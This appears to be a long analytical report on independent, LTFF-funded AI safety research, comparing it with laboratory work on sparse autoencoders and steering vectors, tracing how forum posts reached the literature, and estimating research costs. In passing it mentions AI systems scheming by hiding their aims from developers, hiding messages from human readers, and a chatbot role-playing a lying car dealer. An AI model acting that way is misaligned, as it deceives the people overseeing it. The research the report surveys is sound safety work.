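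They also tested whether features affected the model's behaviour. In sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink, they swapped in feature values from a sentence with a different name. They needed fewer swaps to change the prediction than with principal components, a standard way of splitting up data. Removing a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s". But the autoencoders lost a lot of information. When the team replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning it became about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25.

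Anthropic's team could design the language model as well as the autoencoder. They chose a one-layer model because its features affect the output almost directly, so it is easy to see which words each feature makes more likely. They trained a second copy of the model from a different random start to check whether the same features would appear.

They tested individual features in more detail. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The second model had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

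Adam Jermyn, one of the team, also scored 412 samples without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. Jermyn was the only human scorer and had a stake in the result, but Claude's automated scores were also higher for features. Bricken and colleagues estimated that the 4,096 features preserved 79% of what the layer's neurons contributed to prediction. This estimate can't be compared with the independents' perplexity figures, because the two teams replaced different parts of different models.

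The comparison is more direct on the problem of inactive features. Cunningham and colleagues had mixed success applying sparse autoencoders to the neurons inside a layer, because many features never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Bricken and colleagues reset inactive features during training, and only 168 of their 4,096 features stayed dead, with another 292 active on less than one token in a million. This gave them a working remedy for a problem that the independents had left open, although their much simpler model may have helped.

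### The dispute over their value

In a report with colleagues, Zhang counted the sparse autoencoder work by both independent researchers and Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. A senior figure objected that only Anthropic's paper offered enough evidence to be worth extending, and that the independent work hadn't settled anything.

Anthropic's team had stronger evidence than the independents, with a second model, human scoring and detailed tests of single features. It also had a remedy for dead features. Neel Nanda's early follow-up, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, reproduced the core results on a public one-layer model. Nanda also released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and rough training code. He found that the direction that best detected a feature often differed from the one that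 best rebuilt it, with a median similarity of 0.5. This favoured Anthropic's design, which learned the two directions separately, over the independents' use of a single direction for both.

But the independent work was also worth extending, because Anthropic relied on it. Bricken and colleagues had studied only a one-layer model, and their method might have failed on ordinary models. They cited Cunningham and colleagues' results as reassurance that it would carry over, and later as a reason to expect it to work on somewhat larger models.

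Anthropic's next major paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), trained autoencoders on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Like the independents, it used the activations passed between layers. A member of the independent team wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the design was almost identical to what both teams had been using eight months earlier. Anthropic may not have taken the idea of using these activations from the independents, since other researchers had studied them before either team.

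The independents probably made only a modest difference. One reader of the comparison post called the episode a case of multiple discovery, in which no single team is critical. Anthropic had been working on the problem in parallel and would very likely have published without the independent paper. Without it, readers would have had less evidence, for at least some months, that the method worked beyond one layer. Conjecture's report, written by salaried company staff, had a larger effect on the direction of the work.

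### Doubts about the method

Zhang's high ranking depends on whether sparse autoencoders turned out to be useful, which became less certain in 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on untrained language models with random weights had broadly similar scores on standard quality measures to those trained on trained models. A random network still passes on information about the word it has received, which may be enough to produce features that are easy to describe. A good score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

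This is a bigger problem for the independents, whose main evidence was an automated score. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights. The shuffled model produced many features for single words, but they couldn't make much sense of the others. They had also tested how features affected the original model's output, and a random network's features would be unlikely to have matching effects.

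Both 2023 papers contained early signs of another difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy with no natural stopping point, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up a model's activations. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features, and three in a dictionary of 4,096.

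In 2025 Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues published "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis". Sharkey, Nanda and Joseph Bloom, who had helped to establish the method, were among the co-authors documenting its limits. Bussmann had received $9,057 from the LTFF in 2023 to test whether alignment research suited him.

The penalty can also leave gaps in what a feature covers. Suppose one feature responds to words that start with "s" and another responds to the word "short". The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by using the "short" feature to represent the first letter too, so the "s" feature is inactive on "short", where a user would expect it to be active. David Chanin, Bloom and colleagues named this problem absorption in 2024. Bricken and colleagues had already seen something similar when their main Arabic feature missed a common prefix that activated another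 feature.

Such gaps matter most for safety, where a developer wants to know that a model is not planning something harmful. The independent team member who commented on *Scaling Monosemanticity* doubted that the method could find a particular feature chosen in advance, or all the features in an area. The commenter also warned that feature names could mislead, since by a rough reading of Anthropic's graph, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was clearly about the bridge in fewer than 10% of the cases where it was active.

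In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after simpler classifiers had done better at detecting harmful requests. The team kept working on them, though, and later released Gemma Scope 2. Anthropic also kept refining how the autoencoders were trained, and Cunningham, who worked there by then, co-wrote notes on the training for its *Circuits Updates* (2025). Outside the companies, work on making the autoencoders more robust continued with *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

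In 2026 the method is therefore a widely used research tool with known faults, but it has not provided the complete list of a model's features that both teams hoped it might eventually produce. Zhang's ranking is easier to defend as a judgment about how much research followed than about how much safer the results have made AI systems, and this applies equally to Anthropic's paper and the independents'.

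### Steering vectors

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, changed a model's writing without retraining it. Two of the seven authors, Alexander Turner and David Udell, listed themselves as independent. The others listed MIRI, Anthropic, MATS, the University of Bristol and Arb Research. The group first published the main results on LessWrong, and the LTFF later paid to turn the posts into a paper. The fund also gave $30,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, for the operations of Turner's team.

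The method, called activation addition, starts with two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate". The user runs both through the model and records their activations, h₊ and h₋, at the input to a chosen layer. The difference between them is the steering vector. When the model processes a new text with activation h, the user replaces h with

h′ = h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

at some positions in the text and lets the model continue. The number c sets the strength. If an activation had only two numbers, with h₊ = (4, 1), h₋ = (1, 0) and h = (1, 2), then c = 1 would give (4, 3) and c = 2 would give (7, 4). In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

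Turner and colleagues built a steering vector for weddings in GPT-2-XL by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". At the best layer, more than 90% of steered texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. On 300,000 web documents, half related to weddings, steering made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and did little harm to its predictions on other subjects. With vectors for a range of other topics, steered texts were on topic 5 to 20% more often, except for "art".

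The paper's October 2024 revision reports harder tests on larger models. On prompts likely to elicit abusive text, steering lowered the toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, while the best competing method reached 0.122. Steering also made OPT's text less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. On LLaMA-3, a newer Meta model, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with almost no loss of fluency. LLaMA-3 was already less toxic, so the method had less to improve.

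Researchers had already steered image generators by adding a "smile" direction, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for language models, though they had to run a new search for each vector. In 2023 Li and colleagues, a university team, independently developed a method to make models more truthful, using dozens of examples to train classifiers that picked out the parts of the model to change. Turner and colleagues needed only two prompts and no training, so anyone with a small public model could try their method in minutes.

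Institutional researchers then broadened the work. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues grouped several ways of reading and changing activations under the name "representation engineering". Nina Rimsky, Evan Hubinger, Turner and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2. The method averages the difference in activations over many pairs of prompts, so the result depends less on the wording of any one pair. Hubinger was by then at Anthropic, so independent and institutional researchers were already collaborating.

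Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration Anthropic released in 2024, also combined the two lines of research by steering a model with a direction from a sparse autoencoder instead of a pair of prompts. Anthropic held the bridge feature at a high value, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Cunningham co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which described the feature, as did Monte MacDiarmid, a co-author of the activation addition paper.

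Steering vectors also proved less dependable than the wedding example suggests. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. Researchers have since changed the operation itself. *Angular Steering* (2025), for example, rotates an activation instead of adding to it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, published in June 2026, still cites Turner and colleagues' paper.

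The independents compare better with the laboratories on steering vectors than on sparse autoencoders. No laboratory published a stronger version of their steering result within weeks, and their method was simpler than Li and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues report that LTFF managers worried that easier steering could make AI systems more commercially useful and so speed up their development. Zhang nonetheless guessed that the fund had been right to support the work.

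### Where independents are scarce

Both independent projects used small public models. Autoencoders for larger models require far more computing. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, since each of its million features needs 10,000 numbers to detect it and another 10,000 to reconstruct the neurons' activity. The main autoencoders that Cunningham and colleagues trained had about half a million parameters, nearly 40,000 times fewer. Bricken and colleagues thought that training an autoencoder for a leading model might cost more than training the model. They expected much of the field to become a problem of engineering at scale, in which the leading companies already had expertise.

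Money alone would not have solved this for outsiders. Templeton and colleagues needed the internal activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic doesn't release. Data is another obstacle, because some features are so rare that the autoencoder may have to see a substantial share of the language model's training text, which companies seldom publish. In 2023 the teams had equal access to data, because Anthropic used a public collection called the Pile instead of its internal data so that others could repeat the work.

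Limited access to GPT-4 affected the independents' experiments even on small models. An earlier OpenAI study had used GPT-4 both to describe features and to predict their activity. Cunningham and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5 for the predictions because OpenAI's public service didn't provide the necessary word probabilities from GPT-4. Anthropic's team could use its own model, Claude, for both steps.

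Independents are also poorly placed to test new ways of training large models. In November 2023, the LTFF gave Scott Viteri $10,000 for a year's computing to develop a training method that would encourage models to behave more considerately. He could try the idea on a small scale, but his stated goal was a proof of concept strong enough for OpenAI or Anthropic to adopt the method in their next large training run.

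The grant records can't show how many independents would take on such problems if they had the means. People who want to work on private models have good reason to join a company instead of applying for a stipend, and applicants may leave out projects they know a small fund can't support.

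## How far forum-published work reached the machine learning literature

Independent researchers mostly publish first on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, while machine learning researchers publish at conferences and on arXiv, a preprint server. Forum work can enter the machine learning literature when researchers cite a post, when someone rewrites it as a paper, or when researchers pick up the idea without knowing its source. Nobody appears to have counted how many machine learning papers cite forum posts, so the evidence is limited to a few related counts and a handful of cases.

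### What the counts cover

The fullest survey of alignment writing, *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, books and interviews. The number of articles on the two platforms together rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Most researchers had written fewer than five articles, and six had written more than 60.

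Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that articles on similar subjects got similar lists. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five subfields. Articles on theory, human values and AI governance appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work, such as training agents or correcting language models, appeared mostly on arXiv.

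The forum's three-quarters share depends on how they gathered the papers. Their list of arXiv papers extended an older bibliography and had suspiciously few papers from after 2019, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section. This added 4,621 papers and lowered the forum's share from 75% to 29%. The classifier was fairly weak, though. Given one alignment paper and one other AI paper, it would rate the alignment paper higher about three times in four, so many of the added papers probably aren't about alignment.

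Forum-published work also includes work by researchers at institutions. The three most prolific writers in the largest group of articles, on the foundations of alignment, were Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, with 154, and the MIRI theorists Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, with 95 and 94. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, came fourth with 57.

Kirchner and colleagues used citations only to build a comparison set of papers that alignment papers cited, and didn't look for papers that cited the forum. Later studies haven't measured this either. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) mapped citations among publications from 1995 to June 2025, but its sample came from Scopus, a database of journals, books and conference proceedings that leaves out forum posts. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students,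 mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers by 1,815 authors. The students considered adding citations but decided against it because they couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for age in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints, and because a citation can express approval, criticism or politeness, which makes it harder to interpret than co-authorship.

### What a citation count would miss

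A forum post can influence research without being cited. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, gives an example in a funding application. Alex Zhu, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2019, wrote a forum post explaining the research programme of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Evan Hubinger, who now leads a team at Anthropic, said that the post was the first thing that made him understand the programme as a whole, and that it was a major reason he came to work on it. Lightcone chose this testimony to support a request for money, so it shows that such influence happens but not how often.

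Citations can also make a post look more influential than it is, because a few dozen forum regulars who cite one another's posts could produce a respectable count without any outside readers. *Unintentional AI safety research* suggests that fewer than 400 people worked full-time on AI safety research, while 15,920 people were authors of papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Judging a post's reach therefore requires following individual ideas to see who cites the post and how they came across it.

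### "Simulators" and role-play

In September 2022 a writer using the name Janus posted *Simulators* on LessWrong. Janus argued that a language model trained only to predict text is better described as a simulator than as an agent with a goal, which is how much alignment theory had treated advanced AI systems. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern how people and rocks move without sharing anyone's aims, and called the characters in its text simulacra. A simulacrum can plan and pursue goals, but the same model will just as readily produce a character with the opposite goals, or end the scene.

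*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, May 2023) brought this idea into the academic literature. Murray Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and his co-authors listed EleutherAI as their affiliation. The paper credits Janus for the view of a chatbot as many possible characters at once, and cites a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo on how the training text supplies those characters.

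They illustrate the idea with a game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot never picks one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. In the same way, the chatbot has no settled character, only a range of characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

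The paper was also more practical than the post. Janus was mainly interested in what would happen if prediction kept improving until it produced general intelligence. Shanahan and colleagues wanted a way to discuss a chatbot's apparent lies and fears without treating it as a person, and they suggested how to tell different kinds of falsehood apart. If the model is making something up, its answer will change each time the user regenerates it, but if it learned a wrong fact, the answer will stay roughly the same. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but it has to tell different people different things. A chatbot playing a crooked car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knew only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knew only the age, so one person posing as both buyers could catch it. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models without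 further training on feedback and said it was unclear how well it would apply to models with that training.

*Nature* published the article later in 2023, and after that researchers could use the idea without going back to the forum. In 2024, *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* credited the "simulacra and simulator framing" to Shanahan and colleagues. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) still cites the *Nature* article. Counting only citations of the post would therefore underestimate how far the idea spread. The idea reached general readers separately, through a summary titled *Janus' Simulators* on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten.

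The case is weak evidence for grants to independents, because Janus wrote the post while at Conjecture, the London AI safety company. The LTFF played a smaller part. It had supported Laria Reynolds, one of Shanahan's co-authors, for the 2022 survey of alignment writing, which she and Kyle McDonell wrote with Kirchner. Two other LTFF grantees, Adam Shimi and Nicholas Dupuis, commented on drafts of the post. McDonell and Reynolds had both used Conjecture addresses in the 2022 survey, so the idea probably reached a DeepMind researcher through people who already knew it well, rather than through an outside academic finding it on the forum.

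### Odd tokens

The second idea reached the machine learning literature more directly. In February 2023, MATS participants Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins posted "SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)" on LessWrong. They had found tokens that made GPT-3 behave strangely. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", originally a Reddit username, the model would output "distribute" instead, and it responded to other such tokens with evasions or insults.

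The likely cause is that developers choose a model's vocabulary by finding common strings in a large body of text, then often train the model on different text. A username that appears thousands of times in the first can get its own token but hardly occur in the second. The model never learns what the token means, so the token's internal representation stays close to its random starting values.

In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere developed a systematic test for these tokens. Their paper, "Fishing for Magikarp", takes its name from the post and cites it. They searched models' parameters for tokens that training had barely changed, then checked these candidates by asking the models to repeat them. They found such tokens in many models from different developers. Land and Bartolo had no evident tie to the forum, and their work made its finding useful to anyone who builds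 a language model.

Rumbelow and Watkins's discovery is better evidence for independents, but still borderline, since they did the work inside a training programme. The LTFF's $195,000 grant to Rumbelow was seed money for her organisation, not payment for the post. The discovery also needed no theory of alignment. Developers could check it in minutes and had an obvious reason to care, whereas most posts on the foundations of alignment are harder to check and less obviously relevant to developers.

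Alexander Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" is one of the best-known posts of the period, but it counts as institutional rather than independent work. He wrote it in the year he finished his doctorate and started his fellowship at Berkeley, although the LTFF supplemented his income.

### Paying to turn posts into papers

The clearest attempt to bring independent work into the academic literature was the LTFF's $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid. It paid for them to work with outside writers who would put their results into academic form. The research was already finished and published in two LessWrong posts, one on the internal workings of a network trained to solve mazes and the other on steering GPT-2-XL by adding to its activations.

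Zhang and colleagues write that the managers made the grant because they thought the research was good, expected academic critics to make alignment work more rigorous, and hoped that a proper paper would draw more machine learning researchers to the subject. The managers were also testing whether hired writers could get senior alignment researchers' posts published at a lower cost, since those researchers often have little experience of academic writing and little time to learn. Even so, the grant was larger than the median of about $32,000 for independent alignment awards in the same report, and it paid for no new research.

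The survey *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* supports the managers' view that posts alone would not be enough. It suggests that essays popular in effective altruism may not work well on machine learning researchers, and recommends more technical papers written for them.

The managers worried that better steering would help companies build more capable and profitable systems. That worry applies more strongly to a paper than to a post, because the grant was meant to bring the method to people who build models, and success would increase both its benefit and its risk. Zhang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, raise the same concern. They admit that the fund often found such cases hard to reason about.

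Papers based on both posts came out as preprints in 2023. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues kept improving the steering paper, adding tests on OPT and LLaMA-3 in an October 2024 revision. The LessWrong post had relied on GPT-2-XL, so the added tests are some evidence that the academic format brought more rigour, though nobody can say what the team would have done without the grant. Nina Rimsky and colleagues published a follow-up in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Researchers who now build on the method cite Turner and colleagues directly. Janus didn't write up "Simulators" as a paper, and part of that recognition went to the people who did.

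### The dispute over peer review

Critics think the forums have let alignment researchers avoid the scrutiny that other scientists face. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes this argument at length. Transformer is an online publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field the article criticises.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal and a past LTFF grantee, wrote in 2023 that alignment researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing at conferences. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The conversion grant could help with the second and third reasons but not the first. He also warned that some claims on LessWrong led established academics to see its users as confident beginners.

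Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. The complaint has some support, because Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors before Turner and colleagues did, though by a more laborious method. Another group of researchers fears that work on scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers, may repeat the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach apes language about 50 years ago. They see a risk of groupthink, noting that most papers reporting such behaviour come from a small set of overlapping authors, in a close-knit community that has argued that AI could soon match or exceed human abilities.

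Defenders of the forums mostly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Adam Gleave, the former LTFF manager who founded FAR AI, said that people have usually seen the important papers on social media before a conference starts. Most machine learning researchers also release their work before review, which weakens the contrast between the forums and the rest of the field. Conference reviews are also often poor. ICML, a major machine learning conference, condemned reviewers who had ChatGPT do their reviews.

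Forums also have no company legal review. A former OpenAI employee described a large internal review in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and said that it affected which projects people were willing to start. An independent researcher with a stipend can publish an awkward result the same day, while someone at a laboratory might have a better result and be unable to release it.

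However, the forums are less open than this suggests. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but to become a member a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Personal contacts matter in recruiting too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to take on people he knew than to vet strangers from the internet.

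Forum criticism can be more thorough than a conference review, as Chan, Lang and Jenner's review of natural abstractions was. But forums don't assign reviewers, so a post gets this treatment only if qualified readers choose to spend weeks on it. Most posts get comments and votes, often from people who share the author's assumptions. A conference at least guarantees every submission a few readers the author didn't choose.

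Researchers at AI laboratories read the forums and post on them. Anthropic's first large sparse autoencoder paper, published in 2023, cited the independent researchers' interim reports. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted on the Alignment Forum the results that led it to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Negative results can be hard to publish at a conference, and the people most likely to act on these were already reading the site.

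Moving everything to conferences wouldn't end the insularity either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyses 6,442 peer-reviewed papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

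## What independent research costs compared with institutional research

The LTFF paid between about $20,000 and $220,000 for a year of one person's alignment research. At the low end, Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000 for eighteen months of research and study on corrigibility, the question of how to build AI systems that accept correction. Alexander Turner's one-year grant was at the high end. Most full-time stipends were well inside this range, and those that Zhang and colleagues list for 2023–24 centre on about $80,000 a year.

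| Recipient | Date | Grant | Length | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicky Pochinkov | October 2023 | $71,695 | 12 months | $71,695 |
| David Udell | December 2023 | $80,000 | 12 months | $80,000 |
| Samuel Brown | May 2023 | $82,298 | 12 months | $82,298 |
| Bilal Chughtai | August 2023 | $48,084 | 6 months | $96,168 |
| Thomas Kwa | December 2023 | $75,000 | 6 months | $150,000 |
| John Wentworth | January 2024 | $200,000 | 12 months | $200,000 |

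Some of these people had held earlier grants at different rates. Udell got $100,000 for a year in October 2022, then $80,000 in 2023, which also had to cover computing. Brown's rate fell from about $94,000 to $82,000. The fund was short of cash in 2023, which probably explains part of the drop. Wentworth's funding rose from $180,000 in 2022 to $200,000. Including his first $35,000, the LTFF spent at least $415,000 on natural abstractions.

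Doctoral students cost the fund slightly less. Hunar Batra received $66,046 for a year's tuition and living costs at Oxford, and Cole Wyeth received $50,000 at the University of Waterloo in Canada, about two-thirds of it for tuition. The money also gave them access to a supervisor and a department. The fund granted Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 for nine months of a master's degree at Stanford, but he graduated a term early and didn't need all of it.

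### What organisations spend

Few organisations publish a cost per researcher, so it has to be estimated from tax filings and fundraising budgets. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent $8.23 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces its tax filing. Salaries made up about half of that. The six technical staff named in the filing had a median pay of about $227,000, including what a related organisation paid some of them. Adding about the same again for other spending brings the cost to roughly $458,000 a year per person. American charities have to name only their officers and best-paid employees, so this estimate is too high for a typical staff member.

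Dividing spending by headcount gives a very misleading figure for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* gives its 2024 spending as $2.92 million, with two employees paid for the whole year and a third who left in July. That works out to more than $1 million per person, but salaries were only a quarter of the spending, and the summary doesn't list who or what the rest paid for. The salaries are more useful for comparison. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist, earned $314,922, more than any stipend in the table above.

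Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asks for $4.1 million to employ 12.93 full-time staff in 2026, or $5.1 million to employ 16.02. Forethought studies the wider consequences of advanced AI and does no technical alignment work, so its computing costs are probably lower than METR's. Apart Research runs short research sprints and fellowships for newcomers. The forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* breaks down its appeal for $954,800, which would employ eight people for a year at average pay of $86,400.

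Researchers' salaries at FAR AI fall between these extremes. Siviq, a site that republishes charities' filings, lists $144,055 for Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked with Kwa and Drake Thomas on reward errors.

Companies pay even more. In 2023 Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, wrote that some LTFF grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year for similar research at an AI laboratory. He was defending the size of the fund's stipends and had the strongest candidates in mind. Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers provides a computing budget of about $60,000 for four months and a British stipend of £2,310 a week, according to Granted's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellows 2026 Compute Stipend*, a post on a funding-news blog. At $1.30 to the pound, the budget and stipend together come to about $111,000 for four months.

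| One person for one year | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student at Oxford, 2023 | $66,000 | Tuition and living costs |
| LTFF stipend, middle of the range, 2023–24 | $80,000 | Stipend, sometimes some computing |
| Apart Research | $119,000 | Whole budget |
| FAR AI research scientist | $144,000 | Pay only |
| Forethought, 2026 | $317,000 | Whole budget |
| Anthropic fellow, 2026 | $333,000 | Stipend and computing |
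| AI laboratory researcher, 2023 | over $400,000 | Pay only, for strong candidates |
| METR technical staff, 2024 | $458,000 | Pay and a matching share of other spending |

The figures come from different years, but this affects the comparison much less than the choice of organisation does. If costs rose by 3% a year, an $80,000 stipend from 2023 would cost about $87,000 in 2026. A stipend costs a quarter as much as a post at Forethought and two-thirds as much as one at Apart, where average pay is close to what the LTFF offered.

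### Costs outside the stipend

Grant records leave out several costs, including the staff time needed to award the grants. In the thread that Zhang opened, a manager estimated that the LTFF had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff and made about 250 grants a year. This works out at 12 hours per grant, including time spent on rejected applications. At the median pay of METR's technical staff, 12 hours would cost about $1,400. Some of this work never appeared in the fund's accounts because managers who also worked at Open Philanthropy did it as volunteers.

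The same manager guessed that one Open Philanthropy team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight staff, or about 50 per person, compared with 170 per person at the LTFF. A colleague thought his figures were quite inaccurate and that Open Philanthropy's grants were 10 to 20 times larger than the LTFF's. Large grants cost less to administer per dollar, and the LTFF kept its costs down partly by spending little time on each application.

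Applicants had to wait as a result. In September 2023, the managers put the median wait at about a month and the average at about two. Someone who would otherwise have earned $80,000 a year would lose about $13,000 in two idle months, although many applicants presumably had other work.

Grants also had administrative costs for contracts, payments and legal checks. EA Funds spent about $700,000 a year on operations for its four funds, or about 2% of the more than $35 million they moved in 2022. At that rate, a $40,000 grant would cost $800 to administer. But these costs depend more on the number of grants than on their size, so the percentage is higher for small stipends. The cost per LTFF grant was below $2,800, which is what it would have been if the whole $700,000 had gone on the LTFF's 250 grants. Until 2023 Open Philanthropy paid the whole operations budget, so donors to the LTFF didn't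 see this cost.

Mentors' time is another cost. MATS (2025) promises each participant at least an hour a week with a mentor, plus messages in between. Fifty hours a year at METR's rate comes to about $5,700. This understates the real cost, because an experienced mentor who takes on one newcomer has to turn another away or do less research.

Computing varies more than any other cost. Kwa's experiments on reward errors needed about 13 hours of computing, while Yuxiao Li's $45,000 interpretability grant included $10,000 for it. An $80,000 stipend plus Li's computing budget, the mentor's and managers' time, and the upper figure for operations gives a full cost of almost exactly $100,000.

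Independent researchers bear some costs themselves. Oliver Habryka thought that self-employed people should be paid 20% to 40% more than employees to make up for health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that rule, an $80,000 stipend is worth about as much as a salary of $57,000 to $67,000. Independents are cheap partly because they are paid less than they could earn elsewhere.

### The price of one result

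The independent paper on sparse autoencoders is a good test of what this money buys, because Anthropic produced a close counterpart. In October 2023 the LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000, Hoagy Cunningham $35,923 and Aidan Ewart $7,929 for this line of work, a total of $83,852. These awards mostly paid for later work, since the paper had first appeared in September, so the total is not the cost of the paper.

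The money that supported the paper itself is harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues say a separate $40,000 grant to Smith led to sparse autoencoder work, but they don't date the grant. Cunningham had received $20,000 a year earlier to stop AI systems from hiding messages in representations meant to be readable by people. His MATS place also counts, as does Robert Huben's support from Open Philanthropy, which adds another $40,000 if estimated at Smith's rate for six months.

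| What the price includes | Running total |
|---|---|
| Smith's separate grant and Cunningham's 2022 grant | $60,000 |
| Cunningham's MATS place, at 2026 stipend and computing rates | $87,000 |
| Six months of Huben's time | $127,000 |
| Smith's September 2022 grant, officially for other research | $167,000 |
| The October 2023 awards | $251,000 |

The highest figure is four times the lowest, and none includes Lee Sharkey's time or the donated computing. About $127,000 seems the fairest estimate of what the paper alone cost. Smith's September 2022 grant was for a different subject, though he may have learned things from it that he used later.

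Anthropic's paper almost certainly cost much more. If its five core contributors each spent six months on it at $400,000 a year, their pay alone came to $1 million, eight times the independents' total. The other 19 authors and the computing would add to that. Anthropic's evidence was stronger, though, so the independents were not necessarily eight times as efficient. Neither figure includes the cost of Conjecture's earlier report, which both teams built on.

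Figures for MATS allow a cruder check. By 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers, or roughly one for every three fellows. The summer 2026 programme gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. At those rates, stipends and computing come to about $80,000 per paper, before housing, meals, staff and mentors. These extra costs aren't small, as Open Philanthropy recommended $2.3 million for one cohort's research expenses in winter 2024–25. Many of the papers also had salaried co-authors, so the fellows' costs cover only part of the work.

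### Ten stipends or one team

A simple model puts these costs together with the chance of success:

value per dollar = p × V × c / C

Here p is the chance of a useful result, V is the value of that result, c is the share that would not have happened without the grant, and C is the full cost.

A funder with $1 million for one year could pay for ten stipends at a full cost of $100,000 each, or for a team of three at $333,000 per person, close to Forethought's rate. If the team has a 60% chance of a useful result, that result is worth three times as much as one from an independent researcher, and half of the value in both cases would have come about anyway, then the team is worth 0.6 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.9 independent results. If each stipend has a probability p of producing a useful result, the ten stipends are worth 10 × p × 0.5 = 5p. The stipends are therefore the better buy if p is above 18%.

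All of these inputs are guesses, and changing one at a time moves the answer a long way.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even success rate for stipends |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| The team's result is worth no more than an independent's | 6% |
| The team's result is worth ten times as much | 60% |
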